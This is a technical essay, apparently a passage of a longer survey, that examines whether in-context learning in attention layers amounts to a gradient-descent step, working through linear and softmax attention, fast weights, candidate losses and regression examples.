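For a single linear-attention head, attending to the demonstrations gives exactly the same output as adding the implicit update $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ to the zero-shot weights. Irie and colleagues state this equivalence as a proposition that holds for any keys and values. Their corollary applies it to gradient descent by setting the keys to training inputs and the values to error signals. The output of any linear-attention head can be rewritten as a weight update, but that update need not be a gradient descent step, because nothing in an attention head requires the values to be error signals. Dai and colleagues introduce the term "meta-gradients" explicitly as an analogy, and the analogy with training is imperfect in four ways.

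**The zero-shot weights are not parameters.** The head's pretrained parameters are $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$. The head builds $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ from the test input's tokens, so replacing "Amazing." with "Dreadful." changes $W_{\text{ZSL}}$. Ordinary training updates one set of initial weights, and the model then uses the result on many inputs. In Dai and colleagues' account, the update stays the same across test inputs while the "initial weights" change. The sum $W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ also changes from token to token within one test input, because each new token adds its own outer product, so the head applies each matrix to a single query vector. The comparison to training therefore fits $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ better than it fits $W_{\text{ZSL}}$.

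**The head doesn't compare its values with a label or a prediction.** An error signal is the target minus the current prediction, whereas a value is just a matrix times a token's vector. This makes no difference in the regression example, because the starting weights are zero and the residuals equal the answers. But if the zero-shot weights were already (2, 1), which fit both demonstrations, both residuals would be zero and a gradient step would change nothing. The head would still add (1, 0.6), changing its answer for the test input from the correct 4 to 6.2.

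The example also put each input and its answer in the same token, which ordinary text does not do. In "Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive", the label is a separate token. In the first layer, that token's key and value both come from the word "Positive" (and perhaps its position), so their outer product can't associate the review with the label. One outer product can connect the two only after an earlier layer has moved information about the review into the label's token. Earlier layers could likewise compute a residual and write it into the token, and the values would then be real error signals. Whether a trained model does either of these things depends on its weights, and the derivation doesn't settle it. One can always find some loss whose gradient step would produce the implicit update, but that loss need not measure how wrong a prediction is. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*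 (Irie and Gershman, 2025) gives such a loss for the plain sum.

**The rank of the update is limited.** The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. An outer product has rank one, so the implicit update has rank at most the number of demonstration tokens. If the two film reviews come to 20 tokens and the keys have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, then the demonstrations have no effect on the output for query vectors in a subspace of at least 44 dimensions. Long training on varied data has no such limit in practice. But this is the least serious of the four differences, because a single gradient step on the same 20 tokens would have the same limit, and the 32 demonstrations that Dai and colleagues allowed probably contain enough tokens for an update of this size to reach full rank.

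**Above the first layer, the "zero-shot" weights also depend on the demonstrations.** By the second layer, the test input's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations once, so $X$ itself contains information from them. Suppose we add a second layer to the regression example. The residual connection adds the first layer's output, 2.2, to the empty answer slot of the test token, which becomes $(1,2,2.2)$. If the second layer uses the same matrices as the first, the token's value is now 0.44 and the "zero-shot" weights are $0.44\,(1,2) = (0.44,\ 0.88)$. Without demonstrations, these weights would be zero in every layer. The query vector will generally have changed too. Schlag and colleagues note in another context that, in a model with several layers, each token's vector carries information from the full context in every layer except the first.

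In a deep model, the demonstrations affect a given head's output through the implicit update and also through $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ and $q$, but the formula attributes only the implicit update to them. Fine-tuning a deep network also changes the inputs to its upper layers, but each layer's initial weights stay the same. Even in the first layer, the zero-shot weights match those of a run without demonstrations only if the token vectors don't depend on position. In models that add a position code to each token, putting demonstrations in front moves the test input to later positions, which changes its keys and values.

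### Fast weights

The idea that a network can build a matrix from its context and apply it like a weight matrix is much older than the claim about gradient descent. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a pair of networks that together process a sequence. The slow network learns by gradient descent and, at each step, outputs weight changes for the fast network. The fast network's weights therefore depend on earlier parts of the sequence and serve as short-term memory.

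The slow network could have one output for each fast weight. Schmidhuber's alternative needs fewer outputs because it has one for each unit at either end of a connection. It changes each weight by the product of the outputs for the two units that the weight connects, so the change to the whole weight matrix is an outer product. He tested both versions on a small memory task in which the fast network had to switch on its output at the first event B after the latest event A, however long the gap. The version with one output per weight learned the task within 300 time steps, and the outer-product version within 800. In a second experiment, networks with one output per weight learned to remember in which of three parking slots a driver had left his car while irrelevant inputs came in. After training, the slow network stored the slot as a strong temporary connection from an input unit that represented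 the question "Where is my car?" to the output unit for that slot.

Schlag and colleagues showed that attention without softmax is a system of this kind. The matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ are the slow weights, which stay fixed after training. The fast weights start at zero, and each token adds one outer product:

$$W^{(i)} = W^{(i-1)} + v_i \otimes k_i .$$

After the last demonstration token, the fast weight matrix is exactly Dai and colleagues' implicit update. The test input's tokens then add their own outer products, which sum to the zero-shot weights. So the model computes the "update" before the "initial weights", the reverse of the order that the fine-tuning account suggests. Linear attention gives the same sum in either order, so the formula is unaffected, but the reversal is another reason not to think of the zero-shot weights as the model's state before it learned from the demonstrations.

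The version of linear attention that Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced is fast because of the running sum. A softmax transformer goes back over all earlier tokens whenever it produces a new one. Theirs only updates the stored matrix and a second running sum for the denominator, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. They report predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. But the head can only use what fits in a matrix of fixed size. Irie and Gershman point out that even a memory that keeps every key and value is no more powerful than that matrix unless its retrieval function is as selective as softmax.

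None of this work relied on treating the matrix as a gradient step. Irie and Gershman compare the plain sum to Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both its ends are active, and treat the matrix as an associative memory. The matrix stores each value with a key, and a similar key later retrieves that value. On this account, overlap between keys is a defect. Schlag and colleagues note that retrieval is free of interference only if the keys are orthogonal, and that a matrix for keys with $d$ entries can hold at most $d$ orthogonal keys. In the regression example, the keys (1,0) and (1,1) overlap. A query vector of (1,0) should retrieve the stored value 0.4, but it retrieves 1 because the second demonstration adds 0.6. The added 0.6 is interference if the matrix is a memory, but it improves the regression because it moves the prediction closer to the right answer,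 2. The matrix and its output are the same on both accounts, so we can't choose between them from the algebra alone.

Schlag and colleagues did add the comparison that plain attention lacks, but as a remedy for the limited capacity of the memory. Before storing a new pair, their layer retrieves the value $\bar v_i$ that the matrix currently returns for the key, and stores only a fraction of the difference:

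$$W^{(i)} = W^{(i-1)} + \beta_i\,(v_i - \bar v_i) \otimes k_i, \qquad \bar v_i = W^{(i-1)} k_i .$$

The model computes the fraction $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, from the token itself. (The formula leaves out the function $\phi$ that the layer first applies to keys and query vectors.) If the prompt contains the key (1,0) with the value 2 twice, plain linear attention returns 4 for that key. With $\beta_i = 1$, the corrected version returns 2, because the second copy adds nothing. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) also notes that each change to the fast weights depends on what they already contain in the corrected version, but not in a linear transformer. The corrected version follows the delta rule, so here each token does take a gradient step on a squared error, with $\beta_i$ as the learning rate. But the target of that step is $v_i$, which the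 model computes from the token and which need not be the label of a demonstration.

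## Which loss does the implicit update descend?

Gradient descent always descends some loss, but Dai and colleagues don't name the one that the implicit update descends. The omission matters because the update can improve or worsen the answers depending on the loss.

### A loss that fits any values

Finding a loss for the implicit update is easy. For a head with demonstration keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, define the inner-product loss

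$$L(W) = -\sum_i v_i \cdot W k_i .$$

The implicit update is a gradient step on the loss $L(W) = -\sum_i v_i \cdot W k_i$, which is low when $W$ turns each key into a long vector that points the same way as its value. The loss is linear in $W$, so its gradient is $-\sum_i v_i \otimes k_i$ at every $W$. One step with learning rate 1 therefore adds $\sum_i v_i \otimes k_i$, which is the implicit update. In the regression example, the loss is $-(2\, w \cdot (1,0) + 3\, w \cdot (1,1))$, its gradient is $(-5,-3)$, and a step with learning rate 0.2 adds $(1, 0.6)$.

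This loss has no minimum. Adding $c$ times the implicit update $\Delta W$ to the weights lowers it by $c\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$ ($c$ times the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$), however large $c$ is. For example, doubling the correct weights (2,1) to (4,2) lowers the loss from −13 to −26, even though the predictions for the demonstrations change from the correct 2 and 3 to 4 and 6. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) describes linear attention as gradient descent on an "unbounded correlation objective". In *It's All Connected* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues sorted 19 sequence models by the objective that their internal memory descends. They put linear attention under the dot product and delta-rule layers under squared error, and warn that a memory that is only added to can overflow.

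The derivation of the inner-product loss doesn't depend on what the values are, so they could be labels, noise or labels with the wrong sign. When $W_V$ multiplied the answers by −0.2 in the earlier example, the head took a gradient step on the loss for the answers −2 and −3. Adding any matrix $M$ to the weights is a gradient step on a loss of this kind, namely minus the sum of the products of matching entries of $M$ and $W$. Every linear-attention head therefore takes a gradient step, even one with random weights, so we can't conclude from the identity alone that a head learned anything useful from the demonstrations.

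Experiments that compare in-context learning with fine-tuning therefore need an untrained model as a control. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) included one. Its proposed version of fine-tuning scored much better than the untrained control on the similarity of changes in attention weights, but in most cases only slightly better on the similarity of changes in attention outputs.

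### Squared error needs a start at zero

Squared error is a more sensible loss for regression, since it has a minimum where the predictions are right. With the values as targets, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$, and one step with learning rate 1 adds

$$\sum_i (v_i - W k_i) \otimes k_i \;=\; \sum_i v_i \otimes k_i \;-\; \sum_i (W k_i) \otimes k_i .$$

The first sum on the right is the implicit update. The second is zero only if $W k_i = 0$ for every demonstration key. This holds when $W = 0$, and if the keys span the whole space, it holds only then. If $W k_i \neq 0$ for some key, the values must be residuals for the implicit update to be a squared-error step.

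Suppose the layer in the regression example starts from $w_0 = (1,0)$, which predicts 1 for both demonstrations and for the test input (1,2), where the correct answer is 4. The residuals on the demonstrations are 1 and 2, so a squared-error step with learning rate 0.2 adds $0.2\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(1,1)$. The weights become (1.6, 0.4) and the test prediction becomes 2.4. A step on the inner-product loss doesn't depend on the layer's current predictions, so it adds (1, 0.6) as before. The weights become (2, 0.6) and the test prediction becomes 3.2. The table shows further steps of both procedures.

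| Steps taken | Prediction, squared error | Prediction, inner-product loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 7.6 |

After one step, the inner-product loss gives the closer prediction, but only because the learning rate was small. Each further step on that loss adds another 2.2 to the prediction, while the squared-error steps get smaller as the residuals shrink.

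The two losses and several others give the same first gradient step from zero weights, up to the learning rate, so a head whose output matches that step could be descending any of them. For classification with labels +1 and −1, the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat y})$ has slope $-y/2$ at a prediction of zero, so its first step is the inner-product step at half the learning rate. The targets are ambiguous too, because targets of 2 and 3 with learning rate 0.2 give the same update as targets of 0.4 and 0.6 with learning rate 1.

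The starting weights are a problem for Dai and colleagues' account in particular. They are the zero-shot weights, which have no reason to return zero for the demonstration keys. The demonstration values can't make up for this by containing the right residuals, because those residuals would depend on the test input, as the zero-shot weights do, and the causal mask keeps the test input out of the demonstration values. At most, the values could be residuals relative to something the model computed earlier, such as a guess at the label based on its training or on the preceding demonstrations. One known construction for regression does write residuals into the tokens, but in practice it starts from weights of about zero, where residuals and answers are nearly equal.

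### Keys and values as positive pairs

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, made the inner-product loss explicit and asked what kind of learning it resembles. They pair an attention layer with a separate linear model, the dual model, and train it on the demonstrations:

1. Each demonstration token supplies one training example, with its key as the input and its value as the target.
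2. The contribution of the test input's own tokens supplies the starting weights.
3. The dual model takes one gradient step on the inner-product loss.
4. The trained model receives the query vector as its test input, and its prediction equals the attention output.

Ren and Liu also cover softmax attention by first passing the key and query vectors through a nonlinear function. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning the language model itself. In Ren and Liu's account, the language model stays fixed and the dual model learns, using a loss derived from the form of attention rather than from a task. The loss needs no human-supplied labels because each token's value vector is its target, whether or not the token contains an answer.

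Ren and Liu compare this with contrastive learning, a way of training on unlabelled data. A contrastive method makes two altered versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, and trains a network to give this "positive pair" similar representations. Most methods also push apart the representations of different items, called negatives, because otherwise the network could give every item the same representation. In attention, a token's key and value are two versions of that token, so they serve as the positive pair, and the gradient step makes the dual model's output for the key more like the value.

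The loss has no negatives because it contains only products of a key with the value from its own token, so no term penalises the dual model for mapping a key close to another token's value. Some contrastive methods also omit negatives, but they train networks to produce the representations and then discard the final predictor. Here the fixed matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the keys and values, and the predictor is kept and used.

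Ren and Liu also analyze the loss for linear regression. They cap the size of the weights at that of the true rule and conclude that the best weights under the cap are the true rule. This generally holds only if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. When the answers come from a rule $w$, the inner-product step points along $\sum_i x_i (x_i \cdot w)$, which generally differs in direction from $w$ if the inputs are spread unevenly. In the running example, the step points along (5,3) instead of (2,1). The best weights under the cap are about (1.92, 1.15), which predict 4.22 for the test input instead of 4.

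To test the equivalence, they trained one attention layer on regression problems with 11-entry inputs and 15 demonstrations, built its dual model, and found that the two gave the same output. The theorem guarantees this match, which they point out would hold even for random weights, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the layer learns from its demonstrations. All the training data in a run came from a single regression task, because one layer couldn't learn many tasks at once. The layer could therefore have stored that task's rule in its weights.

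In the more informative experiments, Ren and Liu changed the attention layer in three ways, based on the comparison with contrastive learning. The first adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which gives the loss a minimum and makes attention count the test input's own tokens less. The second subtracts the values of the least relevant tokens, treating them as negatives. The third puts small networks on the keys or values to make the two versions of a token more different. Ren and Liu fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, with each change on four language-understanding tasks. The table gives the best of six settings for each change.

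| | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 56.82 | 90.24 | 88.29 | 68.23 |
| Weight penalty | 61.42 | 90.59 | 88.71 | 65.70 |
| Negatives | 58.92 | 90.00 | 88.64 | 67.15 |
| Networks on keys or values | 59.85 | 90.88 | 88.96 | 71.12 |

Most of the gains are small, and choosing the best of six settings favours the modified models. The largest gain, on CoLA, came from a penalty with the wrong sign, which rewards large weights instead of limiting them. On the regression task too, the penalty derived from the theory made the result worse, while the reversed one sped up training. The only change that helped on all four tests also added parameters. None of the BERT tests included demonstrations in a prompt, so they are more relevant to the design of attention layers than to in-context learning.

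### Scored outputs and the policy gradient

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied a different kind of prompt, which contains several of the model's earlier outputs for the same task, each with a score, and a request for a higher-scoring one. No example shows the right answer, so squared error has no target. They compare learning from these prompts with REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning algorithm that samples outputs, scores them, and changes a model's weights to make each output more likely in proportion to its score minus a baseline, often the average score.

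Their construction treats each scored output as one token $(y_i, r_i)$, where the vector $y_i$ represents the output and $r_i$ is its score. The key and query matrices pick out the last entry, which is 1 in the query token, so the dot product of key and query vector is simply $r_i$. The values are the vectors $y_i$. With $N$ scored outputs, linear attention then changes the final token's vector $h$ to

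$$h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i .$$

Here the dot product measures how good an output was, whereas in regression it measures how similar two inputs are. Attention moves $h$ towards the good outputs.

To compare this with REINFORCE, Kaneko and Baldwin assume that the model gives output $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h \cdot W_{\text{out}}\, y)$. The gradient of $\log P(y_i)$ with respect to $h$ is then $W_{\text{out}}(y_i - \bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. Subtracting the mean from the scores makes them sum to zero, so the $\bar y$ terms cancel and the REINFORCE update becomes $\frac{\eta}{N} W_{\text{out}} \sum_i \tilde r_i\, y_i$, where $\tilde r_i$ are the centred scores. This equals the attention update when $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix and the tokens contain centred scores.

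Centring the scores makes the head move $h$ away from the worse output. If two outputs score 61 and 78, their centred weights are −8.5 and 8.5, whereas using the raw scores as weights would move $h$ towards both. Kaneko and Baldwin use raw scores in their prompts, so they claim only a structural analogy for the experiments. The derivation also assumes a single layer of linear attention and that moving $h$ towards an output's vector makes that output more likely.

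REINFORCE adds no new loss here. Under the exact conditions, its objective $\sum_i \tilde r_i \log P(y_i)$ reduces to $\sum_i \tilde r_i\, y_i \cdot h$, because the normalising term in $\log P$ is the same for every output and also cancels. The negative of this sum is linear in $h$ and has no minimum, like the inner-product loss. Because scores enter through the keys, the update has a meaning that the identity alone doesn't give it.

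Kaneko and Baldwin had models rewrite prompts to improve performance on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained eight scored outputs in ascending order of score. They measured how much the prompt changed each output's log-probability and computed the rank correlation between that change and the score. Across five open models, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 on DROP and from 0.52 to 0.74 on GSM8K, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the scores among the outputs. This drop supports their account if they correlated the changes with the true scores, but it counts against the account if they used the shuffled scores that the model saw, because a head that weights outputs by the displayed number should follow shuffled numbers just as well.

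Removing the scores from the prompt is a cleaner control. On DROP, the correlation averaged 0.63 with decimal scores and 0.06 with none, so the models use the numbers. In some attention heads, the attention scores for the examples tracked the displayed numbers. Halving the output of the heads that tracked them best weakened the correlation by 31 to 42%, while halving the output of randomly chosen heads changed it by at most 4%.

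There is weaker evidence that the models use the scores as REINFORCE does. Kaneko and Baldwin also fine-tuned each model for one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and compared the changes in log-probability with those the prompt produced. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.45 for every model and task (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation). But any mechanism that favours outputs in order of their scores would give a positive value, including one that copies from the best examples. They also found that the change in log-probability per example shrinks roughly as $1/N$, and treat this as confirming the factor $\eta/N$ in the construction. But that factor is in a fixed weight matrix, which can't adjust to the number of examples in a prompt. Softmax is a simpler explanation, because it divides a fixed total of attention among the examples.

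### What would identify the loss in a given model?

The losses differ in whether the update depends on what the model already predicts. A direct test is to check whether the values contain residuals. One could give a model the same demonstration after two different texts, one of which makes the label easy to predict. If the head descends squared error, its value for the demonstration should be close to zero when the label is predictable. If it descends the inner-product loss, the value should be the same after both texts. The test requires access to the model's internals and a way to find the token whose representation combines the input and its label.

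Another test uses only the model's outputs to check whether the update shrinks as the fit improves. Psychologists have run a version of this test on people using structural priming, in which someone who has just read "Anna gave the book to Tom" becomes more likely to use that construction instead of the one in "Anna gave Tom the book". The effect is stronger when the construction is unusual for the verb. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains why this inverse frequency effect separates two theories. If people learn from prediction errors, a less expected sentence should change them more, but if reading a sentence just leaves its structure temporarily active, surprise should make no difference. Surprise also makes no difference to the update under the inner-product loss, because the gradient doesn't depend on the current weights.

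*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports evidence of an inverse frequency effect linked to the verb in large language models. This counts against a fixed-size update, at least for sentence structure. It doesn't single out squared error, because the steps of the logistic loss also shrink, and a model that used Bayes' rule instead of gradient descent would also change more after surprising evidence.

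Residuals on ordinary text can be misleading, even in a model whose layers descend squared error by design. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) examined such layers in models with 340 million weights. For a pair stored at one token, it measured the difference between the target and what the memory returns, relative to the size of the target, before and after the layer stored the next token's pair. In one model, storing the next pair reduced the error for the earlier pair in 51.2% of cases at layer 9 and 30.5% at layer 18. Each write corrects the memory for its own pair, and pairs from unrelated words may conflict. We can expect the residual to shrink only when the examples follow one rule, as demonstrations of a single task do.

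Repeating the demonstrations is the easiest test to run. In the regression example with zero starting weights, linear attention with fixed values predicts 2.2 from one copy of the two demonstrations, 4.4 from two copies and 6.6 from three, overshooting the right answer of 4. If the head recomputed the residual before each demonstration, it would predict 1.96, 2.98 and 3.51, and approach 4. But overshooting alone wouldn't show that the head descends the inner-product loss. A single batch step on squared error computes every residual at the same starting weights, so from zero it also predicts 4.4 from two copies. The two losses give different predictions only from nonzero starting weights. Starting from (1,0), for example, two copies lead to 3.8 under squared error and 5.4 under the inner-product loss.

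In a softmax head, duplicating every demonstration adds to both the weighted sum of values and the denominator that normalizes it, so the output hardly changes if the demonstrations already receive most of the attention. A language model that doesn't overshoot when its demonstrations are duplicated could therefore still have values that contain no residuals.

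## What do softmax and normalization break?

Dai and colleagues drop the softmax to split a head's output into zero-shot weights and an implicit update. Language models keep the softmax, and they also use layer normalization and feed-forward networks, which the derivation leaves out. We can add these pieces back one at a time and see how each affects the regression example, where the demonstrations (1,0) and (1,1) have the answers 2 and 3 and the right answer for the test input (1,2) is 4.

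### The shared denominator

Softmax attention divides its weighted sum by a total to which every token contributes. Let $k'_i$ and $v'_i$ be the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ those of the test input's tokens, with the scaling factor absorbed into the keys. Write $S_D = \sum_i \exp(k'_i \cdot q)$ and $S_T = \sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q)$. The head's output is then

$$\frac{\sum_i \exp(k'_i \cdot q)\,v'_i + \sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q)\,v_j}{S_D + S_T} \;=\; \lambda\, o_D + (1-\lambda)\, o_T, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_D}{S_D + S_T}.$$

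Here $o_D$ is the output of a head that attends only to the demonstrations, and $o_T$ is the zero-shot output. Softmax attention returns a weighted mix of the two, where $\lambda$ is the share of attention on the demonstrations, whereas linear attention would return a sum of two such parts. Exponentials are positive, so adding demonstrations always scales the zero-shot output down. If every token had the same score, 20 demonstration tokens in front of a 10-token test input would cut the zero-shot output to a third of its size, and 200 would cut it to about a twentieth.

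The factor $1-\lambda$ depends on the query vector, so no single shrunken matrix can replace the zero-shot weights for every query. Weight decay also shrinks the initial weights, but by the same factor for every input.

In the example, the linear head multiplied the answers by 0.2, which acted as a learning rate. Softmax already averages, so the values are now the plain answers, 2 and 3. The test token has value 0, so it added nothing to the linear head's output. Under softmax it adds to the denominator, and its key (1,2) matches its own query better than either demonstration's key does. The demonstrations score 1 and 3 and the test token scores 5, so the test token takes 87% of the attention and the head outputs 0.38. Masking the test token's attention to itself removes this problem, and the rest of the example assumes this mask.

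### Weights that sum to one

With only the two demonstrations left, the scores are 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The head outputs $0.12 \cdot 2 + 0.88 \cdot 3 = 2.88$. Better key and query matrices could not raise this to 4, because a weighted average of 2 and 3 cannot exceed 3. A linear layer can predict values outside the range of its training answers. Multiplying the values by 1.39 would produce 4 for this test input but increase the error on others. For the input (1,−2), where the right answer is 0, it would raise the output from 2.12 to 2.94.

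The softmax head is also nonlinear in the query vector. If the head were a matrix applied to the query, doubling the query would double the output from 2.88 to 5.76. The output rises only to 2.98, because doubling the scores sharpens the weights towards the second demonstration. With two-entry keys, the scaling factor divides the scores by $\sqrt 2$, which makes the weights less sharp and lowers the output for the original query to 2.80.

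Listing each demonstration twice doubles the linear head's answer to 4.4 but leaves the softmax head's answer at exactly 2.88. Gradient descent has the same invariance if the loss is averaged over the examples instead of summed, because each example's error signal then carries a factor of $1/N$. The fixed matrices of a linear head can't supply that factor, so the demonstration values no longer match the error signals. The softmax denominator corrects this mismatch, though it breaks the rest of the identity.

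### The exponential as a dot product

The exponential itself does less damage than the denominator. Its power series is

$$\exp(k \cdot q) = 1 + k \cdot q + \frac{(k \cdot q)^2}{2} + \frac{(k \cdot q)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Each term is a dot product of two longer vectors, one built from the key and the other from the query vector. For a key $(a,b)$, the first entries of the longer vector are

$$\phi(a,b) = \left(1,\; a,\; b,\; \tfrac{a^2}{\sqrt 2},\; ab,\; \tfrac{b^2}{\sqrt 2},\; \dots\right),$$

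and the list goes on forever, with suitably scaled products of every degree. Then $\exp(k \cdot q) = \phi(k) \cdot \phi(q)$ exactly. Linear attention keeps only the entries $a$ and $b$.

The numerator of softmax attention is therefore linear attention on these feature vectors:

$$\sum_i \exp(k_i \cdot q)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i \otimes \phi(k_i)\Big)\, \phi(q).$$

The matrix in brackets is an implicit update with infinitely many columns, and everything that held for the linear head also holds for it. Ren and Liu's dual model, a linear layer on $\phi$, covers softmax in this way.

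The denominator is harder to handle. In the same notation it is $\sum_j \phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q)$, so the head's output is one linear function of $\phi(q)$ divided by another. Ren and Liu call the denominator a constant $D$ and place $1/D$ in front of the inner-product loss, but $D$ is constant only for one prompt and one query vector. A query vector at another token has a different $D$ and needs a dual model with a different loss. Their proof also puts $1/D$ into the dual model's initial weights, and $D$ includes the demonstrations' share. Changing the demonstrations therefore rescales the initialization, although Ren and Liu describe different sets of demonstrations as steps in different directions from the same initialization. The theorem is correct for each query vector taken separately, but it doesn't provide a single updated matrix that gives the right output for all of them, which is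 what made the linear version interesting.

An infinite matrix is also impossible to build. To run their experiments, Ren and Liu replaced $\phi$ with random features, a technique from Performer, a fast approximation of softmax attention. Draw a vector $w$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and compute one feature from it:

$$\phi_w(x) = \exp\!\left(w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2\right).$$

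Averaged over all possible $w$, the product $\phi_w(k)\,\phi_w(q)$ equals $\exp(k \cdot q)$. An average over finitely many draws is approximate and improves with more draws. Ren and Liu used 1,200 features for tokens with 12 entries. They used these features in both the attention layer and the dual model, so the match they report is between the dual model and an approximation of a softmax layer.

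### A learning rate that depends on the test input

The same idea works for classification, which is closer to what language models do. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, start with a linear classifier that has zero weights and outputs a score for each of $C$ classes. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. At zero weights every class has probability $1/C$, so the error signal of a demonstration is proportional to its label vector $y_i$ (a 1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere) minus $1/C$ in every entry. The subtracted part moves all class scores equally, and the final softmax ignores such a shift. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore produces the class scores

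$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i ,$$

which a linear-attention head can compute with the labels as its values. As with squared error, the match needs a start at zero.

For softmax attention they add the assumption that every input has length 1, and justify it by the layer normalization in most transformers. The squared distance between two such inputs is $2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x$. The exponential of their dot product is then, up to a constant, the Gaussian kernel, a similarity that falls off with distance at a rate set by a width $\sigma$. Softmax attention becomes a gradient step in the feature space of this kernel, with the step size

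$$\eta(X) = \frac{c_\eta\, n\, e^{1/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i \exp(x_i \cdot x / \sigma^2)},$$

where $c_\eta$ is a constant that the trained matrices determine.

Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate and point out that it also depends on the test input $x$. It is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to $x$. An ordinary learning rate can't depend on the test input, because training finishes before that input arrives. The term renames the shared denominator, and it fits well if we imagine a new training run for every test input, but poorly if we imagine a single adapted model that then answers questions.

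### Layer normalization and feed-forward networks

Layer normalization applied before attention changes the tokens from which the keys and values are computed. Rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the token (1,0,2) becomes roughly (0, −1.22, 1.22) and (1,1,3) becomes (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). This changes the keys, and the answers 2 and 3 become 1.22 and 1.41. With the same matrices as before, the demonstrations now contribute −0.61 to the linear head's answer instead of 2.2. The identity still holds, since it allows any keys and values, but the update no longer equals the gradient step on the original problem. Training would find matrices better suited to normalized tokens, but no fixed matrix can undo a rescaling that differs from token to token. The distortion is probably smaller in a real model, whose tokens have many more than three entries.

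The original transformer adds the attention output to the residual connection and then normalizes the sum. The next layer receives this sum divided by its standard deviation, so the size of the demonstrations' contribution depends on everything else in the vector. Ren and Liu leave normalization out and list this as a limitation.

Feed-forward networks also interfere with the addition. The step that sets negative entries to zero acts on the attention output $h$ as a whole, so the network's response to a sum of contributions differs from the sum of its responses. Ren and Liu write this step as a diagonal matrix $M$ of ones and zeros that keeps the positive entries and deletes the others. The network's output then looks linear,

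$$W_2 M (W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = W_F h + b_F, \qquad W_F = W_2 M W_1 ,$$

and they obtain a dual model for the full transformer layer by training towards $W_F v_i$ instead of $v_i$, with $b_F$ as a fixed bias. But which entries $M$ keeps depends on $h$, and $h$ already contains the contributions of the demonstrations and the test input. The training targets therefore depend on the result of the computation they are supposed to explain. Ren and Liu acknowledge that $M$ varies with the prompt and hold the prompt fixed.

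### Small scores and paired heads

Softmax is nearly linear when all the scores are close to zero. If $s_i = k_i \cdot q$ is small, $\exp(s_i)$ is about $1 + s_i$, and the weight of token $i$ is about $(1 + s_i - \bar s)/N$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. The output is then approximately

$$\bar v + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big((k_i - \bar k) \cdot q\big)\, v_i ,$$

with $\bar v$ and $\bar k$ the average value and key. This is linear attention with the factor $1/N$ and two differences. The average value appears as an extra term, and each key loses the average key.

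A second head can cancel the extra term. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single layer of softmax attention with several heads on regression prompts and found that the heads sorted themselves into pairs of opposites. Some heads compare inputs by $\gamma\, x_i \cdot x$ for a small positive $\gamma$ and add their result to the prediction. Others compare by $-\gamma\, x_i \cdot x$ and subtract theirs, and any remaining heads fade to zero. The layer's prediction is

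$$\mu \left( \frac{\sum_i \exp(\gamma\, x_i \cdot x)\, y_i}{\sum_i \exp(\gamma\, x_i \cdot x)} - \frac{\sum_i \exp(-\gamma\, x_i \cdot x)\, y_i}{\sum_i \exp(-\gamma\, x_i \cdot x)} \right),$$

whether it has two heads or more. Both averages contain $\bar y$, which drops out, and what remains for small $\gamma$ is a gradient step from zero weights on inputs with their mean subtracted, at learning rate $2\mu\gamma$. The pair also gets around the range limit, since $\mu$ times a difference of two averages can be any number.

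He and colleagues show that the learning rate settles near $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,d/L)$, where $d$ is the number of input entries, $L$ the number of demonstrations and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the answers. For 5 entries, 40 demonstrations and a noise variance of 0.1, this is 0.88. They also prove that the learned predictor's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. A single-head layer has a higher error than a multi-head layer because it can't cancel the average. It remains a kernel regressor, which predicts an average of the answers weighted by similarity.

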